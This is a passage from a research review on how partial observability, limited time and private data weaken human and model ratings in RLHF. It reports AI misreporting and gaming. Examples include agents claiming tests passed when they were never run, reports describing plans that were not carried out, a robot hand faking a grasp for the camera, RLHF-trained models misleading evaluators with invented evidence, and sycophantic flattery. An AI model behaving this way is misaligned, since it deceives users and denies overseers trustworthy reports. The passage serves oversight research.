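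These experiments are also very small. The rater was simulated, the training data consisted of 28 pairs of possible runs with exact choice probabilities, and the reward model was a short list of numbers. The experiments confirm that the mathematics works when its assumptions hold, but they don't measure how often people's ratings cause these faults in a chatbot.

### How realistic the assumptions are

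The theorem about deceptive inflation and overjustification holds even if the rater's belief is badly mistaken and the developer doesn't know what it is. To recover the true return, however, the developer must know the belief. Beliefs differ from one rater to the next, and nobody forms a probability for every possible sequence of events in a long task. A rater who sees turns 33 to 38 of the walking holiday conversation probably never consciously estimates the chance that the user has kidney disease.

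The fixed rule linking events to views is a simplification too. A redactor may mask a date in one phrasing and miss it in another, and a rater may scroll up only some of the time. The theorem doesn't cover cases with this kind of randomness, but the randomness doesn't make the ratings any safer. The results on ambiguity hold without a fixed rule. Lang and colleagues show that the ratings still determine the true return in one special case, where the view is noisy but hides nothing systematically and the rater reasons perfectly.

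They also leave out systems that report their own results directly to people, such as an agent that tells a client that investments are growing when they aren't. This omission is important for chatbots and agents, because raters often see mainly what the model wrote.

Finally, the formula for choices assumes that raters have stable values and depart from them only at random. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that inconsistency was systematic in two public datasets of human ratings. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Removing annotators at random would also flip some close verdicts, so the 18.6% doesn't measure bias alone. But if raters' choices partly reflect the wording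 of a question or the order of the answers, a developer who infers values from those choices will mistake some of these effects for values. Lang and colleagues describe their own assumption as optimistic and expect problems in practice to be at least as bad.

Seeing everything that has happened so far may not be enough either. *RLHS* (2025) deals with raters who mispredict what will happen after the interaction, and distinguishes this from the problem of hidden information. A rater could read all 40 turns about the walking holiday and still not foresee what the user will do with the advice.

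### Beliefs about features

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) replaces beliefs about whole sequences of events with beliefs about features, such as whether a piece of code is valid, simple or insecure. It assumes that a rater adds up the value of each feature, weighted by how strongly the feature seems to be present.

In one of their examples, a rater judges several pieces of code and doesn't notice that one has a security flaw. If the rater never believes that any of the code has such a flaw, the ratings contain no information about how bad such flaws are, and a reward model that favours insecure code would fit them perfectly. Adding a single piece of code whose flaw the rater does notice fixes this, even though the rater still misses the first flaw.

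Suppose a rater gives 3 points to valid code with a flaw they didn't notice and −5 to valid code with a flaw they did. A developer who knows what the rater noticed can conclude that a flaw lowers the score by 8 points and deduct 8 from the first score too. Standard training would treat the two scores as contradictory opinions about the same kind of code. The developer can therefore correct for flaws the rater misses, as long as the rater sometimes recognises each kind of flaw that matters and the developer knows when.

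Nobody has a complete list of the features that a rater cares about. Lang and Forré prove that the developer can use a different, richer set of features, provided that this set can express everything in the rater's own set and that the ratings leave no ambiguity in the richer set. They propose taking the features from the internal activity of a capable language model. A developer might imitate the rater's blind spots by instructing the model to think like a typical human evaluator, or by using an earlier, less capable version of the model. Lang and Forré call this imitation the most speculative part of the proposal, partly because an instruction can change what a model writes without changing what it represents internally. The paper contains no experiments.

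A simpler suggestion applies when the rater would understand the missing information if shown it. The developer trains the reward model only on what the rater saw, then gives it the full record when it scores the agent. This is the same choice as the one between original and redacted prompts. A reward model trained on error logs that were hidden from the rater learns that such logs go with high ratings. A model trained only on the closing messages can't learn this association, and it may learn from openly reported errors that errors are bad. Whether it would apply that lesson to the full log needs testing, and Lang and Forré propose an experiment that compares the two methods.

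Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, argue that belief models specified by hand don't carry over to open-ended language tasks. They train a second model to read the agent's full record and point out deception, while a fixed checker decides whether each accusation is supported. Confirmed accusations reduce the agent's reward. For this to work, the expected penalty must exceed what the agent gains by deceiving. In the repair example, concealment gains 7.6 points over an honest report, so if the checker confirmed half of all concealments, each penalty would have to exceed 15.2 points. On role-playing tasks with small language models, the method reduced deception 26% more than the strongest alternative they tested. It works only if the deception leaves a trace in the record and the checker recognises it.

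### Why this isn't selection bias

Selection bias concerns which cases raters judge, whereas partial observability concerns how much they see of each one. In the repair example, if raters judged every task the agent attempted, there would be no selection bias, but a concealed failure would still appear to be worth 7.6. Reweighting wouldn't help, because a weight based on what raters saw would be the same for successes and concealed failures. Conversely, raters could see the complete log of every task they judge and still judge only easy tasks.

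The two errors also need different tests. Researchers can test for partial observability by having raters judge the same items again with the full record. They can test for selection bias by having raters judge cases from outside the usual pool while seeing only the parts of the record they normally see. Privacy rules hinder both tests, since the first requires showing raters text that was meant to be hidden from them and the second requires conversations they weren't supposed to open. Conversations from volunteers would allow the first test but not the second.

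## Human judges of long conversations and long tasks

Raters can miss what matters even when nobody hides anything from them. The material may be too long to read in the time available or too technical to follow, or the harm may come only after they have rated it. Researchers have run into these limits since the early RLHF experiments.

### Clips of a second or two

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents on people's choices between pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long. Contractors took three to five seconds on average to compare a pair. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which the researchers made themselves in less than an hour.

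People needed a while to understand even a very short clip, and for clips beyond a certain length, judging time grew in step with clip length. The reward model learned more per comparison from longer clips but less per frame, so the team chose the shortest length at which judging time grew this way. That may have been too short for some tasks. In the game Qbert, the player that learned from human choices never beat the first level, and the researchers suspect that the short clips confused people.

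A clip shows how an agent behaves at one moment, but the developer wants to know the value of everything it does. Christiano and colleagues' reward model gives each moment a score and adds the scores up:

P(clip A preferred to clip B) = sigmoid(sum of scores in A − sum of scores in B)

Judging short clips works for running or backflips, where each moment looks good or bad by itself. But suppose a household robot picks up a cup and carries it carefully around the kitchen without ever putting it down. Any two-second clip of this looks fine. Another robot puts nine cups away and drops the tenth, so one of its clips looks terrible. A reward model trained on such clips could give the higher total to the robot that never finishes. Christiano and colleagues mention that a reward model could score whole sequences instead, but people would then have to judge whole sequences.

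Clips also show only what the agent has learned to do so far. When the researchers used only comparisons from the start of training, with software in place of the human judge, the agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long rallies. Their usual method therefore keeps collecting comparisons as the agent improves.

The best-known failure from this work came from the camera's view, not the length of the clips. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to place its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. This is an early example of what Lang and colleagues later called deceptive inflation. More time or expertise wouldn't have helped the evaluators much, because they couldn't judge depth from that view. The researchers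 solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene.

### Convincing answers under a time limit

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether RLHF makes a model's mistakes harder to catch. In a reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The researchers hired 35 people through the freelance site Upwork, many of them teachers, writers or editors, and gave them three minutes to decide which answer was right. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (roughly 3,750 words), so at 240 words a minute the evaluators could read only about a fifth of a typical passage.

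In a programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct. They could run it and write their own tests. For each task, the evaluators judged the answers a model gave to 250 questions before and after RLHF.

| Task | Wrong answers approved, before | After | All judgments in error, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
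| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The models barely improved at the tasks. With the task-specific reward model, the evaluators did worse than chance. The readers used their full three minutes both times and the students spent slightly longer on the later programs, so the evaluators weren't being lazy.

In the reading task, RLHF made the model's arguments more consistent and its invented evidence more believable. In the programming task, the model was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, which imitated how students had checked programs in a pilot study. It learned to write tangled programs that passed every test the students thought of. One program passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's full set of tests. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but was clear enough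 for a student to find the mistake.

Time was the main limit for the readers. The correct answers came from groups of three to five people who had read the same passages with no deadline. The students were probably limited by both time and expertise, because an experienced programmer might have written harder tests in the same ten minutes.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that much of the effect came from faults in the training setup. In the reading task, the reward model saw the question, the two answers and the model's argument, but not the passage, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. The training code also cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. When the critics reran the training, the model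 gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

Chandna and colleagues then supplied full passages, switched to a newer model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. They tested only the general reward model and didn't repeat the study with human evaluators. When they shortened the passages again but kept the newer model, it learned little, though its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. The full passages were therefore not the only change that mattered.

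In a reply included in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a forum version of the critique, Wen and colleagues say they withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long article. That is only partly convincing, since a hurried person can still look up a quotation.

The critique makes the study weak evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people. The human results still hold, because evaluators did approve more of these models' wrong answers. The critique also makes the study more relevant to confidentiality. A rater who can see a chatbot's summary of a contract but not the contract itself is in the same position as the reward model that never saw the passage, so the ratings would reward summaries that sound right.

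### Rating advice after its consequences

In *RLHS*, evaluators had to rate advice before anyone knew how it had turned out. The experiment involved an online shop whose chatbot could see each product's features and prices, while customers had to ask about them. A customer might need a television with 8K resolution, and a model trained on ratings given at the end of the chat learned to say that televisions had it when they didn't.

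The proposed remedy is to simulate what happens next and show the outcome to the evaluator before asking for a rating. The simulation doesn't depend on what the chatbot claimed, so raising the customer's hopes doesn't improve the chatbot's rating. Even an inaccurate simulation should have this advantage.

The researchers tested the finished chatbots on 200 people, half of whom used each version:

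| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the chat (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |
| True value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |

The true value is −1 for a product that doesn't meet the customer's requirement, 0 for buying nothing and 1 for the cheapest suitable product. Right after the chat, people rated the two chatbots about equally, so those ratings didn't show that one chatbot was making customers worse off.

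A language model played the customer and also gave the ratings used in training. The study therefore shows that customers misjudge advice they can't yet check, but it doesn't show that human raters would teach a chatbot to lie this way. More reading time or expertise wouldn't have helped the customers, because the shop hid the facts until after the purchase.

Simulating the outcome was easy because a table listed every product's features. Most advice comes with no such table. In the walking holiday conversation, a simulator that didn't know about the user's kidney disease would probably predict that the ibuprofen eased the knee pain. A rater who saw that prediction would approve the advice with more confidence.

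### Reading what an agent did

An agent that fixes a program or books a trip may take hundreds of steps, and it usually finishes by writing a short report. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared such reports with the logs of 5,851 real coding sessions. A typical session had 59 actions and a report with four claims. On average, the report referred to 9.4% of the actions. Some omissions are harmless, since readers don't need a list of every file the agent opened. But reports were only slightly less complete in sessions where developers later had to change the agent's code, so a thin report is only a weak sign that the code has problems.

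The claims themselves are a bigger concern. When the researchers checked 99 of them by hand, they found support in the log for only 36. They chose the 99 to cover different kinds of verdict, so the share of supported claims across all reports could be quite different. One agent reported that all tests had passed, but it had only searched the test files and never run them. The researchers also found that the further an agent departed from its plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan instead of what it had done.

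Checking the final result catches only some of these problems. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) looked at 58 customer service tasks in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet had earned a perfect score for the outcome. Automated checks of the full records found that the model had broken at least one procedural rule in 48 of them. Many of the violations were minor, such as writing to the customer and using a tool in the same message. A rater who saw only the outcome would miss these and any serious ones.

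People can also misjudge the outcome even when they have the full record. For *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), an expert rechecked 30 apparently successful runs from an existing benchmark and found that eight had failed. In one, the agent was supposed to find an item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, but it picked an item with a phone screenshot.

#### Agreement on results, steps and causes

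Annotators agree fairly well on whether an agent succeeded. For *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), nine graduate students watched recordings of agents operating phones and read the agents' reasoning. Pairs of students agreed on 88.4% of the success labels. Successes and failures were almost equally common, so this corresponds to a kappa of about 0.77. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), annotators with a detailed rubric, the full list of actions and the screenshots reached kappas of 0.77 to 0.88.

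Human judges can also agree about single steps. In *When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026), three annotators decided whether each of 2,264 actions served the user's task, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.84. Another annotator had first removed uninformative steps, such as clicks on empty parts of the screen.

Finding the step where a long task went wrong is much harder. For *LongRCA Bench*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) had 22 computer science students look for the earliest decisive error in failed runs that averaged 156 steps. Two students who read the same run chose the same step only 40.3% of the time, and their choices were more than 20 steps apart 38.1% of the time. A typical error was followed by 48 more steps. In one run, an agent planning a trip mistook the nightly price of a room for the price of two nights. Later checks corrected a different sum in the budget but repeated this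 mistake.

These students could read everything and knew that the run had failed, so they were limited by time and expertise. Some runs may also have had more than one reasonable answer. Length and technical content seem to make the task harder. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), agreement on the critical step (kappa) was 0.91 on customer service tasks but 0.67 on longer runs with more code.

High agreement can also come from reviewing the same draft labels. For *Failure as a Process* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 drafted labels for 1,184 failed coding runs, and two people reviewed each draft against the complete record. Their kappas ranged from 0.78 to 0.94. The runs were shorter than Zhang and colleagues', averaging 42 steps, but two people who start from the same draft may also accept the same mistakes. Zhang and colleagues' students had model-written factual summaries for navigation, but no suggested answers.

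#### The cost of reading everything

Reading a full record takes a long time, even with a model's help. In *Beyond Final Answers* (2026), reviewers had a language model's assessment of each record and still spent 8 to 12 minutes on it. In *Counsel* (2026), annotators only checked errors that a model had already flagged, which took about 20 minutes for a customer service record and 30 for a coding one. Labelling every record three times and resolving the disagreements took about 800 hours for *OSReward* (2026), a benchmark of agents that operate computers.

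A preference comparison needs two records. At 30 minutes each, one comparison would take an hour and cost $17 to $20 at the rates Nieman Lab reported for rating work. Christiano and colleagues' contractors could compare about 900 pairs of clips in an hour. A developer therefore has a strong financial reason to show raters the agent's own report instead, even when nothing in the record is confidential.

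#### Better displays and summaries

A clearer display can save time and help people find facts. In *AgentGUI* (2026), eight people answered questions about what agents had done, and a new interface raised their accuracy from 80% to 93%. In *From Watching to Steering* (2026), which used ten coding records, people answered 95% of questions correctly with a visual display and 76% with the ordinary log.

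Deciding whether an agent's answer is right seems to benefit less. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of 12 people each, all employees of a large technology company. In the first, people asked an agent whether annual passes to an aquarium would save their family money. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong result. In six, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it, and only three people noticed.

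The second study tested three kinds of summary. People recognised 39% of wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when shown a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The comparison is rough because each kind of summary came with different tasks, but people's explanations are consistent with the difference. They often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process looked reasonable, and a flowchart mainly shows the process.

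For the third study, the researchers linked the list of requirements to the full record. People were right in 37 of 48 judgments with this new display and 35 of 48 with the old one, which is no meaningful difference. They found errors faster with the new display, in about 230 seconds instead of 271. But they were also more confident when they approved a wrong answer, averaging 4.8 on a seven-point scale instead of 3.6.

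The green ticks beside the requirements may partly explain people's misplaced confidence. The researchers based the ticks on the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met still got one. Nothing was confidential in these studies, and people could even search the web for the right answer, but time and attention limited how much they checked. A rater who could see only the summary would have the same misplaced confidence and no way to check the ticks.

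### Faults that build up over many conversations

Some faults are visible only across several answers. There is little direct evidence on whether human raters notice them, because in experiments like these people judge one answer, purchase or task at a time.

Growing flattery is one example. Suppose a chatbot endorses half of a user's plans at first and 60% of them a few months later, though the plans are no better. A rater who reads one endorsement has no reason to object to it. Even if the rater read 100 of the later exchanges, the margin of error would be about ten percentage points either way, so they would need to read more than 100 exchanges with the same person to be fairly sure of the change.

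A developer could look for this fault without showing anyone a user's history. It could record how long each user had been talking to the chatbot, then have raters judge 1,000 separate conversations with new users and 1,000 with long-standing ones. A ten-point difference would stand out in a sample of that size. The developer would still have to rule out the possibility that people who stay for months bring better plans.

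Growing dependence is harder to detect this way. Suppose a user asks how to reply to a text from their sister. The request could come from someone who asks for such help once a year, or from someone who has asked 14 times that day and no longer answers any message without help. The two conversations might be identical, and a rater who knows nothing else might judge the same answer best for both. To tell the users apart, a rater would need to see their other conversations. Anthropic separates conversations from user IDs before review, which protects users but also prevents raters from linking one user's conversations.

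A more diligent rater can't overcome a confidentiality limit like this one, because spending an extra hour on one conversation wouldn't reveal anything about the user's other conversations. By contrast, Wen and colleagues' readers could have finished the passage with another 13 minutes, and a developer can pay for that time or hire a better programmer.

At most, a careful rater can notice that information is missing and decline to choose. Christiano and colleagues let their contractors decline, and excluded the pairs the contractors couldn't compare from the training data. But if raters decline mostly when the facts they need are confidential, the reward model learns least about those cases, which is another form of selection bias.

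Sometimes a developer can show raters the deciding fact without revealing the rest, much as the white lines showed depth to the people judging the robot hand. If a customer's code is confidential, software could still show the rater whether the agent ran any tests. That would have exposed the agent that reported passing tests it had never run. This approach wouldn't help with the sister's text, because the deciding fact there, how often the user asks, is itself private.

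## Ratings by users and by software

A rater may know that ibuprofen can harm people with kidney disease but never find out that the user in the walking holiday conversation has it. The user knows about their kidney disease but not about the risk from ibuprofen. A language model could have both pieces of information, since it can read all 40 turns without showing them to anybody. Users and software are therefore the two obvious sources of ratings for conversations that outside raters aren't allowed to open, but those ratings are hard to check if nobody else can read the conversations.

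### Thumbs and side-by-side choices

Users mostly rate answers by clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or by choosing between two answers shown side by side, as ChatGPT occasionally asks them to do. A side-by-side choice is an ordinary preference comparison, so a reward model can train on it directly. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down rates only one answer. To learn from these ratings which of two answers about tax is better, a model has to compare answers that different people got to different questions, and some of those people will have clicked thumbs-down because they disliked the tax rather than the answer.

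Users have advantages that no screen design can give a paid rater. They can remember earlier turns of the conversation, they know what they meant by "the second one", and they see the text unredacted. But they aren't paid to read both answers carefully, and the developer can't give them test questions with known answers, as it can with paid raters, because users choose the questions.

Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose a way to find careless users without reading anything they wrote. The developer takes the two answers from different models, one of which is better on average. Careful users will then pick the better model's answer more often than careless ones:

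P(user picks the better model) = 1/2 + η × (μ − 1/2)

Here μ is how often a fully attentive user would pick the better model, and η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 for someone who clicks at random to 1 for someone who always chooses carefully. If μ is 0.74, a fully attentive user picks the better model 74% of the time, a half-attentive one 62% and a random clicker 50%. An algorithm estimates how attentiveness varies across users, then estimates each user's attentiveness from their tally of choices. The developer discards the labels from the users with the lowest estimates.

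With 50 choices per person, the estimates are rough. A careful user's share would typically fall within about six points of 74%, and a random clicker's within about seven points of 50%. The algorithm can usually tell these two apart but will often misplace a user who falls between them.

Cai and Li tested the method on 400 simulated users who made 50 choices each. A reward model made the careful choices and chance made the rest. They then trained a chatbot on the labels and measured how often it beat the version they had started with:

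| How often careful users pick the better model (μ) | All labels | Most attentive 80%, as estimated | Filtered by true attentiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 58% | 64% | 67% |
| 74% | 60% | 64% | 67% |
| 50% (same model twice) | 59% | 59% | 67% |

Filtering helped except when both answers came from the same model, because careful and careless users then split their choices in the same way.

The simulated users followed the formula, so the test can't show whether real users do. The main analysis also assumes that μ is the same for every user. A person who asks only easy questions, which both models answer well, will split their choices evenly and look careless even if they read closely. Cai and Li suggest grouping similar users or taking the prompts into account.

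The developer also needs to know μ. A user who picks the better model 60% of the time could be fully careful if μ is 0.6, or choosing almost at random if μ is 1. Cai and Li suggest estimating μ by having engineers or language experts label a few tens of examples, but these labelers would need permission to read them.

### What users reward

Even careful users can reward the wrong behaviour. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it too sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model's replies flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

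The update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, among other changes. OpenAI trains on a weighted mix of signals, and it believes the changes together weakened the influence of the main one, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The combined score can come to favor flattery even if the main signal is sound. Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer 0.5 points above a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer 0.8 points higher. If thumbs make up 20% of the total, the candid answer scores 0.24 points higher overall, but if they make up half, the flattering answer scores 0.15 points higher.

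OpenAI's checks before the release had a similar weakness. They relied partly on users' approval, so they were unlikely to catch a fault that came from training on that approval. The update did well on standard tests, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. OpenAI then gave the update to a small number of users, whose thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side choices and usage suggested that they liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt "slightly off", but OpenAI went ahead because of the users' reactions.

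It is uncertain how much of the fault came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update also changed the model's use of memory and added fresher data, and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It gave no comparison of versions with and without each change. The user test is firmer evidence because, whatever caused the fault, users approved of a model that OpenAI withdrew days later.

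OpenAI has since committed to blocking releases over such concerns even when user tests look good. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Weighting long-term satisfaction should help with advice that visibly goes wrong, but less with flattery that the user never recognises.

#### Approval of harmful conversations

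Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, found a similar pattern among users of Claude. They used software to identify conversations that could disempower someone by distorting their beliefs, making moral judgments for them or taking over decisions that should reflect their own values. The data included more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Those with moderate or severe potential for any of these harms got a thumbs-up more often than average.

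Approval seems to depend on whether users notice the harm. When a conversation showed that the user had come to believe something false, the approval rate was above average. The rate was well below average when users had acted or judged something in a way that conflicted with their own values. In these conversations, users often expressed regret.

Users gave a thumbs up or down to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a less compliant answer. The share of rated conversations with disempowerment potential rose during the study, but this may partly reflect a change in which conversations users rate. If better models make fewer basic mistakes, users have fewer of them to complain about, and other conversations make up more of the sample.

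Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. They used 360 synthetic conversations designed to elicit disempowering answers from a chatbot, with 32 possible answers to each. Picking the answers that the reward model scored highest didn't change the share of disempowering ones much. The scores didn't favor such answers, as users appeared to, but they didn't reliably penalize them either.

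#### Experts, ordinary people and language models

Outside raters can miss the same kind of fault. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 answer about 3,000 Reddit posts by people who were venting or asking for advice. It answered each post three times, once with no special instructions, once as a close friend and once as a therapist. The study measured how much each answer soothed the writer, offered another way to see the situation (reframing), and agreed with the writer's view of what had happened and who was to blame (endorsement).

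Two clinically trained annotators, 94 ordinary adults and two LLM judges rated some of the answers. The judges were Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. Agreement here is a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses:

| | Soothing | Reframing | Endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two experts with each other | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| Qwen with the experts' average | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
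| Claude with the experts' average | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Ordinary people's average with the experts' average | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| Qwen with Claude | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.75 |

The language models' ratings of endorsement were closer to the experts' than ordinary people's were. This doesn't mean the models' ratings were better than the experts', because averaging two experts' ratings removes some of the noise in each. By majority vote, ordinary people noticed 18 of the 30 instances of endorsement that both experts marked. They also rated the friend's and the therapist's answers about equally helpful, although in the full set the friend agreed with the writer's account of causes 13 percentage points more often.

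The ordinary people in this test judged answers to strangers' posts, although the paper's title suggests they were users rating their own conversations. The people who wrote the posts might have judged the answers better or worse. Someone who complains about their sister knows more than a stranger about what she did, but also has more reason to enjoy hearing that she was wrong.

It also isn't clear that endorsement is especially hard to notice. With only 30 instances, its true detection rate could plausibly be between 42% and 75%, and ordinary people caught only 67% of reframing, which is within that range. Endorsement isn't always a fault either, since a person whose employer has cheated them may need to hear that they're right.

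### Software that reads in place of people

A company can run a language model on conversations that none of its staff open. The simplest use is to describe the conversations without rating them. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, explain how Anthropic's system for this works:

1. A model summarises each conversation, for example by stating what the user asked for. Its instructions tell it to leave out private details.
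2. Software sorts summaries with similar meanings into clusters. There can be thousands.
3. Clio discards any cluster that comes from too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. A model reads a sample of the summaries in each remaining cluster and writes a title and description, again without private details.
5. Another model reads the descriptions and removes any cluster that still contains private information.
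6. A model arranges the clusters into broader groups, which analysts can browse on a map or as a tree.

For the walking holiday conversation, the first step might produce "plan a walking holiday", and analysts might see a cluster called "Plan outdoor trips and choose equipment". Most analysts can't see the conversations themselves, but some authorised staff, such as those who enforce Anthropic's rules, can open examples. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that processing 100,000 conversations would cost $48.81, or about a twentieth of a cent each.

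In a test on 5,000 conversations, automated checks found private information in about 10% of the conversations, 1.5% of the summaries and none of the cluster descriptions. Clio has no mathematical guarantee of privacy, such as differential privacy, so its protection depends on how well these steps work. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper about extracting private information from Clio's output, gives 50 chats as an example of the minimum cluster size.

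Clio could supply the share of conversations that are sensitive, which reweighting requires, but it would be much less useful for finding rare problems. If only a few people ask about painkillers and kidney disease, the third step discards their cluster. When people checked the summaries, the most common fault was leaving out some of the user's requests in long conversations on several topics, so the knee question might never reach the second step.

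OpenAI used fixed categories instead of clusters to study what people do with ChatGPT. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) had language models classify a representative sample of conversations. The paper says that a prompt defines each set of categories, which lets the researchers classify messages "without any human seeing them". Harvard Gazette (2025) reports that the model sorted nearly a million messages by answering questions such as whether a message was about work or asked for personal advice. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* puts the whole analysis at 1.5 million conversations.

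The share of messages unrelated to work grew from 53% to more than 70%. The researchers also had the software estimate how satisfied users were, which is a kind of rating.

### Judges and training rewards

A developer can rate private conversations by replacing questions about topic with questions about quality. Sharma and colleagues did this with 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations that seemed irrelevant, leaving 110,233 (about 7%). A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated each remaining conversation from "none" to "severe" for each kind of harm. The researchers then used Clio's method to describe the patterns.

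The judge found severe potential for distorting someone's beliefs in 0.076% of all conversations, or about one in 1,300. It found moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three harms in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software development.

A judge's scores could also serve as rewards in training. The judge would read the conversation and score a new answer against a written rubric, and that score would replace the reward model's. Cai and Li mention LLM judges as an existing alternative to reward models trained on human comparisons. The deception checker that Li, Liu and colleagues tested on role-playing tasks is another example of software that supplies part of a reward.

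It is less clear whether developers use judges' scores on private conversations to reward chatbots. OpenAI writes that its reward signals come from "a variety of sources", but doesn't say whether such scores are among them. Sharma and colleagues used their scores for measurement, and recommend that developers build reward models that take empowerment into account.

A judge needs to be more reliable when it is used for training than when it is used for measurement. If a judge approves 2% of the bad answers it reads, the measured average will be slightly too favourable. But a chatbot trained on the judge's ratings can learn to give the kinds of bad answers the judge approves, just as it can learn to exploit a reward model's mistakes.

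### Checking a judge on conversations nobody may read

To find out how accurate a judge is, people have to read some conversations and compare their own labels with the judge's. If they aren't allowed to read private conversations, they have to check the judge on others and assume it is as accurate on the private ones.

| Software | Reported accuracy | Data behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Clio, sorting ordinary chats by topic | 94% | 19,476 chats that Claude wrote |
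| Clio, sorting chats about harmful subjects | 84% | 19,488 chats that Claude wrote |
| Clio, summaries | 96% | 200 real chats, half of them flagged as potentially harmful |
| Clio's privacy auditor | 98% | 1,237 cluster descriptions, about half with invented private details |
| Disempowerment judge | 74% exact, 96% within one level | 350 ratings of 50 chats from users' feedback |
| Emotional support judges | Kappa of 0.63 to 0.72 | 60 answers to public Reddit posts |

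Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT* reports a check of software labels against human labels on 149 conversations from WildChat. The human labellers agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.46 on the topic of a conversation but only 0.13 on the quality of the interaction. They agreed so little about whether a conversation went well that there is hardly a right answer to check the software against.

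Some of the figures in the table are less impressive than they look. The disempowerment judge used four levels: none, mild, moderate and severe. A judge that always answered "mild" would be within one level of the right answer unless that answer was "severe". The test included extra conversations that an earlier classifier had rated severe, which makes it harder to score well this way. But one person supplied all the human labels, and every conversation was in English.

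#### Rare harms

A small test also can't establish how often a judge raises false alarms about something rare. A judge that made no errors on 50 conversations could still have an error rate of up to about 6%. In the disempowerment study, about 7,350 of every 100,000 conversations passed the first filter, and the judge rated 76 of them severe for distorted beliefs. If it wrongly gave that rating to 1% of the conversations it read, it would produce about 73 false alarms, nearly enough to account for all 76.

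Most of the flags are probably correct. The descriptions contain consistent patterns, such as a chatbot confirming that intelligence agencies are following the user. But Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their figures as precise.

#### When accuracy doesn't carry over

The conversations that people check can differ a lot from the ones a developer wants to measure. In the disempowerment study, the first filter kept about 22% of conversations with user feedback but 7% of ordinary ones. Public collections differ too. Tamkin and colleagues found many requests for image-generation prompts in WildChat, and more attempts to test a model's limits in LMSYS-Chat-1M than in Claude's traffic.

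Synthetic conversations have other problems. Claude wrote the ones that Clio sorted, and a model may classify its own writing more easily than a real user's. Clio did worse on harmful subjects, but Tamkin and colleagues suspect that Claude's reluctance to write about them lowered the quality of those conversations. When people read real conversations, they judged 98% of the summaries accurate for flagged conversations and 93% for ordinary ones. This test measured summaries rather than sorting, but its results don't suggest that Clio is weaker on harmful subjects.

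A made-up example shows what can go wrong. On public conversations, a judge catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. On private conversations, it flags 13.5% of all answers. The developer can estimate the true share of harmful answers from this equation:

flagged share = 0.90 × true share + 0.05 × (1 − true share)

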